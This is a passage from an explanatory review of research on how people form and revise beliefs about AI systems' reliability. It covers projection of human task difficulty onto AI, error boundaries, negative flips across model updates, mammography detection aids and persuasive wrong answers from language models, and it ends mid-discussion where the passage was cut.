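Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this result using *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. In this state, a person makes the best choice given their belief, and of the beliefs they are willing to consider, theirs best fits the results of that choice, even if it fits poorly. Under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of task is never an equilibrium. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if its success rates on the two kinds of task are high enough in combination. Not using it at all is always an equilibrium, because someone who never tries the AI sees nothing that could correct a low opinion of it. If the technology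 improves gradually, a firm that projects therefore adopts it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI seemed. One group saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and produced sample answers with a typewriter effect. The other group saw a "black box", described without reference to humans. The researchers expected the neutral presentation to reduce projection. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI, saw whether the answer was right, and earned 3 cents if it was. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind, for a larger reward.

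| Final choice | Human-like presentation | Neutral presentation |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.016 and p = 0.046), but the groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the 34% and 15% are about 20 and 9 people. These figures come from a second round of the experiment. In an earlier round, with 150 and 159 participants, the neutral presentation also reduced full adoption but did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so in the second round they described the problems as grade-school and high-school level.

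More than half of the participants who encountered Morgan chose to use it only for hard problems. Under the theory, no one who projects fully would make that choice, so full projection can describe only some of the participants, at least after 60 rounds of feedback.

It is also unclear whether the neutral presentation worked by reducing projection. Before the 60 problems, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones. For the black box, they expected 75% and 63%. The gap between easy and hard was no smaller for the black box, so the average participant still seems to have expected the AI to struggle with the same problems as humans, but had a lower opinion of it overall. On the other hand, the difference in full adoption remained at about 20 percentage points when the researchers controlled for these initial beliefs. In the earlier round, participants'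 beliefs about the AI's performance on easy problems were also less closely related to their beliefs about hard ones when the AI was presented as a black box.

By the end, participants estimated that Morgan, the AI, solved 71% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, so on average they had learned that difficulty made no difference to its success. But they underestimated people's advantage on easy problems. They thought people solved 72% of these, when the true figures were 78% for people and 66% for Morgan. Giving Morgan all 20 final problems therefore looked nearly harmless, and the actual loss was small. It would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, against 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for relying on people alone.

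### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

People can project their own sense of similarity onto a machine, as well as their sense of difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, finds the prepared question closest to the one a user asks and shows the answer to it. The site's staff have checked the answers, so Dewey typically fails by giving a sound answer to a different question. Because it measures similarity differently from a human reader, it can confuse two questions that no person would mix up.

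Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which users had asked the same thing in different words and received different useless answers. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Parents rated how useful each answer was. Others estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the two answers were equally useless but one was a much more reasonable mistake.

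In the main experiment, 905 current or expectant parents read three good answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. Of these parents, 451 saw the more reasonable mistakes and 454 saw the less reasonable ones.

| | More reasonable mistakes | Less reasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

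Unreasonable mistakes also lowered belief in the chatbot's accuracy 80% more than reasonable ones did, and trust ratings 75% more. The difference in link choice is clear (p = 0.005), but the difference in later use is much less certain because it comes from about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other.

Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that users infer too much from unreasonable mistakes. Such mistakes would suggest serious incompetence in a person, but Dewey makes them even though users find most of its answers very useful. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their different estimates of its accuracy cannot both be right.

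Differences in what participants noticed may explain part of the result. The researchers warned the parents who rated usefulness that some answers might appear useful at a glance. Participants in the main experiment may have taken a few of the more reasonable mistakes for good answers, whereas advice on baby food is hard to mistake for advice on car seats. Similarly, participants in Papenmeier and colleagues' study had a higher opinion of a classifier whose errors they had overlooked.

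In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could account for these reactions in training by giving extra weight to the mistakes from which users infer the most, rather than only maximising the quality of answers. This might keep people from abandoning a good system after one absurd answer, but it could also leave mistakes that are just as harmful and harder to spot.

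### Why a better model can be used worse

Dreyfuss and Raux's laboratory participants generalised within one subject. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one subject to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

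For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not affect how well they expected arithmetic questions to be answered. To avoid filling the dataset with such pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and then mostly used pairs of that kind in the next stage. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

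Vafa and colleagues tested the predictions on 492 further pairs of questions. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT would correctly tell which was which 81% of the time. The figure was 60% for predictions based only on whether the model's earlier answer was right, and 64% for GPT-4 prompted with ten examples. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about.

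Some of the pattern fits the ability model. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time. In one example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on people's confidence in the model's ability to answer a chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to affect it. Many pairs of questions showed no effect, which shows that people do not assume a single ability for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as more closely related to physics than to literature.

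People choose which tasks to give a model by generalising from what they have seen it do, and these choices determine how well it performs in use. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user works out that the weaker model can do only arithmetic and limits it to that. But when the user sees the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus, they conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

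With 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger model gives 200 right and 100 wrong. The stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can, but accuracy on the questions the user chose falls from 100% to 67%. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the weaker model is the better choice for this user.

Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models, the most capable being GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate how well people would expect a model to perform after seeing one of its answers, and compared those expectations with its actual performance. A model scores higher when people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. Wrong answers count for more when the user is more cautious. For someone who uses a model whenever they think it more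 likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. For someone who requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379, and the small model Alpaca had the highest, 0.392.

The reversal is a gap of only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and may well be due to chance. At the 99% setting, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's answers, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. A model gets practically no credit for getting fewer wrong. The result therefore means that people would be slightly less prepared for a GPT-4 error when one occurred, not that GPT-4 would cause more errors overall.

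The direction of the result nonetheless has a plausible explanation. A more accurate model gives its users more right answers to generalise from, which makes them more confident in its answers to related questions, including those it still gets wrong.

### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked people's beliefs as they moved between tasks. The 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Across 7,200 trials in total, participants chose whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own.

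Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. When their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished grammar checking thinking the AI was 90% accurate would begin travel planning with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than someone who finished thinking it was 60% accurate.

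If systems that do well at one task tend to do well at others, it makes sense for users to carry over some of their judgment from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task, which is too strict for real systems. In this experiment, however, the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately, so good grammar checking did not predict good travel planning.

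Within each task, participants also updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. For example, if the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 65%, the average participant would lower it to about 72%. A mistaken belief from an earlier task would therefore take longer to disappear.

People can react too little to evidence in general and still give too much weight to an easy failure compared with a hard one. Slow updating is therefore compatible with Raux's claim in the interview that people overreact to easy mistakes and hard successes.

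Whether participants accepted the AI's output depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was. The paper is inconsistent about self-confidence. According to the abstract, confident participants relied on the AI less even when their beliefs about it were the same, but according to the introduction, self-confidence did not predict delegation after controlling for beliefs.

### When projection is a sensible default

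Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. Most users know little about how a system works or what its developers trained it on, but they know a lot about what people find hard. Learning about each kind of task separately would eventually give users more accurate beliefs, but it requires many more observations. Until they have made those observations, they might miss out on using the system for tasks it does well.

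Projection works better as a shortcut the more closely the machine's failures follow human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the 414 mathematics problems to Google's Bard, and its success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each point of human difficulty. Participants had expected almost exactly this slope from ChatGPT, so their assumption about difficulty, though wrong for ChatGPT, would have been about right for Bard.

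A user who doesn't know whether a machine's failures follow human difficulty should give some extra weight to an easy failure, and should also treat it as evidence that the failures are unrelated to human difficulty. Suppose the user considers the two possibilities equally likely, and the failure rates are those in the constructed example. After one easy failure, the probability that the machine is strong falls from 50% to 26%. The probability that its failures follow human difficulty falls from 50% to 25%, because a machine with human-like difficulties would rarely fail an easy task.

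These two changes have opposite effects on what the user should expect on hard tasks. The machine now seems weaker, but also more likely to be one that does as well on hard tasks as on easy ones. Its expected success rate on a hard task therefore barely moves, from 56% to 55%, whereas for the user who projects fully it fell from 45% to 33%. A user who keeps projecting will miss that an absurd mistake is a reason to doubt that human difficulty is a good guide to this machine.

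Projection probably matters less for school mathematics now than it did with ChatGPT 3.5. GPT-4 solved about 98% of the easiest of Dreyfuss and Raux's problems and roughly 90% of the hardest, which leaves little room for serious misjudgement. Models still fail elsewhere on tasks that people find easy. GPT-5.5, for example, did poorly on Zhang and colleagues' visual puzzles. On such tasks, projection can still mislead users, more likely into trusting a model too much than too little. Someone who has seen a model solve an olympiad problem may assume that it can trace a rope through a tangle. In the belief experiment, a problem's difficulty for humans also affected people's reactions more when ChatGPT solved it than when ChatGPT failed.

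How strongly people project today is less certain. The belief experiment ran in December 2023, and only 24% of the participants who judged ChatGPT had ever interacted with AI. Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change as they understand language models better, and recommend collecting new data over time. In Anthis and colleagues' 2026 experiment, error location had a weak effect on bids. That would be consistent with a decline in projection, but the experiment differed from the earlier ones in too many other ways to establish that projection has declined.

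## Learning where a system fails, and what an update changes

A few early errors shape a user's first impression of a machine, but someone who uses it every day has many more chances to learn where it fails. A radiologist might notice that the software often misses tumours behind the collarbone, and start checking that area unaided. A system's *error boundary* is the line a user could learn to draw between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A user who knows the boundary can accept the machine's answers on one side and override them on the other.

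### A game with an unreliable adviser

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn such a boundary. Online workers inspected objects on a virtual assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin advised them on whether each object was defective. Workers could accept the advice or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. After each round, they saw the result of their choice.

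The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could learn only when Marvin was wrong, not how to inspect the objects themselves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the reason for such an artificial task: in a real workplace, differences between users may reflect their experience in the field more than their knowledge of the AI.

If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its advice is worth 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. Workers therefore needed to find the objects on which Marvin was very reliable.

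In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice on small blue circles. After learning to override those too, the worker made a mistake on another red one before realising that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45, although the objects had only three visible features.

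Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Teams earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when objects had more visible features. However, adding conditions to a single combination raised earnings, even though the boundary then took longer to describe. Bansal and colleagues attribute the increase to the errors becoming more specific.

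Workers also learned better when Marvin's errors were consistent. When it erred on 70% or 85% of the objects in the faulty group and on none outside it, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When it erred on 85% of that group and 15% of all other objects, the share making the best choice stayed near 50%. Workers in this last version also had less reason to learn, because accepting advice outside the faulty group was worth only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents if Marvin never erred there. A worker who always pressed "compute" therefore gave up very little.

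Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can produce different team results. Their comparison of consistent and inconsistent boundaries is weaker evidence for this, because Marvin was right more often in some versions than in others. They also hired only 25 workers per version and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed people who tried but failed to learn.

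Users who know where a system fails can sometimes prevent its errors as well as override them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers rigged an AI to fail in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who knew this could lure the enemy elsewhere before using the AI.

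### A better system and a worse team

Users learn where one version of a system fails, and an update can change where it fails. In a hypothetical example, a company uses a system to read 1,000 invoices a month. The system misreads all 100 handwritten invoices and reads all 900 printed ones correctly, so it is 90% accurate. A clerk has learned to read the handwritten ones herself. She is right 80% of the time on any invoice she reads, so together they get 980 right, or 98%.

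After an update, the system correctly reads the 60 invoices handwritten in capitals. It still misreads the 40 in joined-up writing and now also misreads 30 printed invoices in foreign currencies. Its errors fall from 100 to 70, and its accuracy rises to 93%.

The clerk still reads all 100 handwritten invoices, getting 80 right, and still accepts the system's answers on the printed ones, of which 870 are right. The team's accuracy falls to 95%.

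| Constructed example | System alone | Clerk keeps old habits | Clerk knows the new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 98% | – |
| Update fixes 60 errors and adds 30 | 93% | 95% | 98.6% |
| Update fixes 30 errors and adds none | 93% | 98% | 98.6% |

Both updates are equally accurate, and the clerk would eventually do equally well with either, but only the one that adds errors harms her before she adjusts.

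In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed a score for this difference:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The update that adds 30 errors scores 870/900, or 96.7%, and the other scores 100%. In the same assembly-line game, the researchers made Marvin more accurate partway through. Workers did better after compatible updates, but an incompatible update could lower the team's earnings even though Marvin had improved.

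They also proposed a way to train more compatible updates, by adding a penalty for new errors:

training loss = L(new) + λ × [old version right] × L(new)

L(new) is the new version's ordinary loss on a training example, and the bracket is 1 if the old version got that example right and 0 otherwise. With λ set to 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts double. The researchers tested this on predictions of reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital, with old versions trained on 200 cases and new ones on 5,000. Ordinary retraining improved accuracy but introduced many new errors. Raising λ at first improved compatibility while reducing accuracy only slightly, but raising it further reduced accuracy more.

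### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that change in this way. In the invoice example, it is 3%.

The negative flip rate equals the new version's error rate minus the share of cases both versions get wrong (here, 7% − 4%). For a given accuracy, an update is therefore most compatible when its errors overlap most with the old version's. This overlap keeps the user's knowledge of where the machine fails valid, unlike overlap between the machine's errors and the user's own, which limits what the user can correct.

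Negative flips, where a new system gets wrong what the old one got right, can occur even when overall accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would produce about 5.2% negative flips.

The researchers also gave extra weight to images the old version got right, the same idea as Bansal and colleagues' penalty. With a smaller network trained twice on the same images, this lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.4% to 5.7%. On a second collection of images, it raised the rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. A penalty that helps with small tables of patient or credit data may therefore not work for large networks, which can memorise their training examples.

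*Focal distillation* worked better. It trained the new network to match the old network's scores for every category, with six times as much weight on images the old one got right. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version reduced flips further, to 1.7%, but required about 16 times as much computing.

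Focal distillation was much less effective when the new version had to recognise additional categories. When the number of categories rose from 500 to 1,000, 8.1% of images from the original categories flipped from right to wrong without the method, and about 7.1% did with it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also identifies adding categories as the situation in which negative flips are most likely.

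### Updates to language models

Language models show the same pattern. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted successive versions of several models to the same tasks. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but the answers to 10.3% of all questions went from right to wrong.

They then trained the new version further, pulling it towards the ordinary update wherever it predicted the next piece of text correctly and towards the old version wherever it was wrong. Negative flips fell by 40%, to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Much of the fall came from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors overall tends to make fewer new ones. If flips had stayed in proportion to the rate expected from independent errors, they would have fallen to about 7.8%. The method had little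 effect when the new version was already far more accurate than the old one.

More recent measurements still find negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates within families of small open models. On two sets of programming problems, at least 8% and 6% of the problems the old version had solved defeated the new one in every update. (These are shares of the cases the old version got right, so they are higher than Yan and colleagues' measure would give.)

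One flip in their study was on a problem about the weekly earnings of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students paying $15. Qwen 2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen 3 answered $2,925, the total for 13 classes, as if there were only one weekday. A user who had learned to trust the old model with school arithmetic would have had no reason to expect this error. The researchers did not let the models reason at length before answering, so the rates may differ for products that allow it.

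In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) also tested commercial models. The models graded how relevant passages were to search queries, and the researchers counted a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human's. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model version.

When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the share of correct grades on one collection fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. So at least 20 of every 100 grades must have gone from right to wrong, more than a third of those the old version got right. With a different grading procedure, the same update raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1%. Yu and colleagues report that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but still made new errors, misgrading 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

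Some of these flips may be random. Yu and colleagues ran several Gemini versions three times and found that average agreement with people varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual grades can change between runs even when the average does not, so the number of flips between two runs of the same version would be a better baseline.

Updates also affect qualities that marking answers right or wrong doesn't measure. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) checked whether updated versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 still met particular requirements for their answers. Performance fell in 22.9% of the combinations tested. Falls of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements the user had not stated. For example, one GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, so a user who had never needed to ask for this would have had to start asking.

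### Whether users can relearn

Workers in Bansal and colleagues' game did learn, so users can be expected to adapt to an update, but their errors in the meantime can take a long time to offset. Once the clerk fully knows the new boundary, she and the updated system are only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the old team. Until she adjusts, her old habits lower the team's accuracy by 3 points. If she processes 1,000 invoices before adjusting, she and the system make 30 extra errors, and it takes another 5,000 invoices to make up for them. If the next update arrives sooner and moves the boundary again, she may never catch up.

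Long experience can also slow relearning. Biswas and colleagues' benchmark for rational belief updating treats a person's existing belief like a count of past successes and failures, so a belief based on more cases takes more evidence to shift. Suppose the old version had read 200 foreign-currency invoices correctly, and the new version then misread 20 in a row. If the clerk gave every result equal weight, she would still put the system's accuracy on such invoices at 91%. Most people would suspect a change before then, but if she knew about the update, she could discount the old record immediately.

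She also has to find out about the errors. The game showed workers the result of every round, but a company may not discover a misread invoice until a supplier complains weeks later.

### Boundaries too complex to learn

Another objection is that open-ended systems may have no boundary people could learn. The objects in the game had a few visible features, while requests to a chatbot can differ in countless ways. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips from signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' probabilities. The best signal depended on the task and the update, and combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone. Ordinary users cannot see most of these signals.

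Users may still learn roughly which kinds of task to check. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that results for database queries and login functions remained stable across versions, while results for tasks that required data in a fixed format changed more. A programmer could learn to check formats after every update, even without being able to predict which answer will fail.

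If a system's errors have no pattern that users can learn, users have nothing to relearn after an update. A clerk who had accepted every answer would see accuracy rise from 90% to 93%. Compatibility between versions therefore matters most for people who have learned where a system fails. It also matters for software that depends on the system's output, since a program cannot adapt to a new format by itself.

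### Keeping old errors

Developers who preserve old behaviour may also preserve old mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' penalty does not reward this directly, because it adds weight only to cases the old version got right. Training the new version to imitate the old one, as focal distillation does, is riskier. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small image network with a larger one, their error rates imply that the ordinary update fixed errors on 9.3% of images and introduced new ones on 4.9%. With focal distillation, the update introduced new errors on only 2.9% but fixed errors on only 6.6%. The corrections lost therefore slightly outnumbered the new errors prevented.

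That trade may still be worthwhile for a user who knows the old boundary. The clerk already handles the old errors herself, so a new error does more harm than an uncorrected old one. If a user accepts every answer, the two do equal harm, so the more accurate update is better.

Echterhoff and colleagues see value in a new model repeating even the old model's wrong answers, because users may have found ways to cope with familiar mistakes. They also warn that their method could transfer biases from the old model to the new one, but they did not test for this. Consistency is a poor reason to keep an error that harms people who never see it, such as applicants whom a system wrongly rejects.

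### What users need from release notes and tests

A clerk who knows only that accuracy has risen from 90% to 93% cannot tell which invoices to check. She needs to know how the update affects each kind of invoice:

| Kind of invoice | Old version | New version | What the clerk should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten in capitals | Wrong | Right | Start accepting the answers |
| Handwritten in joined-up writing | Wrong | Wrong | Keep reading them herself |
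| Printed, foreign currency | Right | Wrong | Start reading them herself |
| Other printed invoices | Right | Right | Keep accepting the answers |

She most urgently needs to learn about the new errors. Learning only about the foreign-currency invoices would raise the team's accuracy from 95% to 97.4%, while learning only about the capitals would raise it to 96.2%. Release notes that list improvements but not new failures leave out the more valuable information.

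*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that developers give users *behaviour descriptions*, its term for this kind of information about how a system performs on particular groups of cases. The groups have to be defined by features the user can see. The clerk can recognise a foreign currency, but not an input on which the model's internal probabilities have shifted.

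Developers do not know every customer's work, so organisations also need their own tests. They can keep a set of past cases with verified answers, run the old and new versions on it, and count negative flips separately for each kind of case. The most important cases to include are those that staff now accept without checking, because nobody is likely to catch new errors in them. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change without any update.

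Small tests can miss a problem. If 100 cases of one kind produce no negative flips, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A single test's result may also go out of date without an announced update. In the comparison of Claude models, a database function passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, although random variation could also explain the failure.

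If a test finds a kind of case that the system handles worse after an update, the organisation can send those cases to the old version for as long as the provider keeps it available. Sheng and Lu demonstrated a basic form of this, using their signals to choose which cases to send back. In the invoice example, sending the 30 foreign-currency invoices to the old version would raise the system's own accuracy to 96%, and the clerk could keep her old habits and still get 98%.

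## Which machine errors people catch and which they copy

A clerk who knows which invoices a system misreads will still encounter errors she did not expect. Whether she catches them depends on what she does after seeing the system's answer.

### From the machine's answer to the final decision

A person who checks a machine's answer may or may not form a view of their own beforehand. They then see the answer, check it, and keep or change their decision. The result can be written as

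share of machine errors corrected = (right alone × kept) + (wrong alone × repaired)

Of the cases the machine gets wrong, "right alone" is the share that the person would get right without help, and "wrong alone" is the rest. "Kept" is the share of the person's correct answers that they keep after seeing the machine's wrong answer. "Repaired" is the share of their wrong answers that they correct by checking.

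In the 1,000-case example used to explain the overlap measures, the machine makes 100 errors, and the person alone would get 70 of those cases right. Suppose that after seeing the machine's answers, the person keeps 80% of those 70 correct answers and gets 10% of the other 30 right. The person is then right in 59 of the 100 cases, and joint errors rise from 30 to 41. Overlap measured after people see the machine's answers therefore depends partly on how persuasive those answers are and how well people check them.

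Checking a machine's answer can fail in several ways. If the person and the machine share a blind spot, the person corrects almost none of the resulting errors, because they check the answer with the same knowledge that led them to make the same mistake. A persuasive wrong answer makes people give up their own correct answers. And when a detection aid misses something, there is no answer to check, so the person may assume there is nothing to find.

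### Missing alarms in mammography

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested what happens when software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays is wrong. An earlier British trial had found that the software made no significant difference to readers' accuracy, but only about 16 of its cases were cancers that the software had missed. The new study used 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had failed on 20 of these cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking only the wrong areas in the other 11. Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's marks, and they did so poorly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without the marks.

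| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with false marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases left unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded six that experienced readers considered undetectable, readers with the software still recognised only 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for those without it.

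The two groups of readers may also have differed from the start, because the researchers could not assign them at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Readers with the software recalled fewer patients of every kind for further tests, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall patients in general. That could explain part of the gap between the groups, but it does not easily explain why the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and 9 points for correctly marked ones.

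The researchers had told readers to look at the films before the marks. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. Either response would have been reasonable in the earlier trial, in which all 20 readers had taken part, because each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers.

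Nobody told the readers about the change, and some did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful because they saw fewer distracting ones. Like users after an unannounced update, these readers were relying on an outdated idea of which cases the software got wrong.

### Why misses are harder to catch than false alarms

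The software's false marks did no visible harm in this study. Readers who saw the marks made the right decision on 92% of the normal cases that had them, compared with 87% for readers who did not see them, but the difference was not statistically significant. A false mark shows the reader where to look, and a skilled reader can then dismiss it, but to catch something the software missed, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no software.

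Laboratory experiments suggest that people search less carefully when they have an aid. In a 2012 eye-tracking study, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had untrained observers look for targets in noisy images, some with an aid that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, the aid improved overall performance, but observers examined less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than they missed equivalent targets without the aid. In a second experiment, the marks gave information about whether an object was a target. This aid neither improved performance nor significantly increased misses of unmarked targets.

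In Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's experiments, misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust. People may therefore trust two aids equally even if they would catch many more of one aid's errors than the other's. False alarms still add work, because someone has to examine each one. The mammography software placed about two marks on an average case.

### An average that hid opposite effects

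In the earlier British trial, 50 readers examined each of 180 cases twice, once with the software and once without. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for opposite effects that might have cancelled out in the average. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software, and each reader's skill by the share of cancers the reader recalled without the software minus the share of normal cases the reader recalled. They then used a regression to estimate how the software changed the chance of detection at each combination of difficulty and skill, and divided the readers and the cancers into groups based on the result.

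| Cancers detected | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, without the software | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most skilled readers, without the software | 92% | 40% |
| Software alone | 82% | 27% |

With the software, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer (3.4 to 25.7) of the harder ones, which most readers miss. That is roughly 32 more detections in 1,980 readings and 13 fewer in 90. The gains were therefore larger in total, but they came on cancers that most readers find anyway.

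The table also shows that the software detected most of the easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, so it offered readers the least help with the cancers they also found difficult.

The harm to skilled readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the estimated effect changed sign. They also identified the six best readers from their results without the software. Some of these readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse on a second reading with or without help. If the six were really no better than the others, their detection rate on the harder cancers would be expected to fall from 40% to 29% anyway, which would account for about 11 of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, because readers' skill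 was not significantly related to the share of cancers they detected.

When they analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, they also found no significant effect on the most skilled readers, so the results do not show that wrong marks caused the harm. The case for checking subgroups is stronger than the evidence for this particular division of readers. An unchanged average could mean that a tool has no effect, or that it helps some readers and hinders others.

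### Persuasive answers

Unlike mammography software, which only marks an image, a language model can also give reasons for its answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study of 758 management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, is the best-known early evidence on what happens when such an answer is wrong. The researchers designed one business problem to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The spreadsheet data seemed complete, but the right conclusion depended on details in interview notes. About 84% of consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those using GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. The study shows that skilled professionals can do worse with AI help than without it, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to where current models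 fail.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes an answer persuasive to trivia players. In two tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave the answer that counted.

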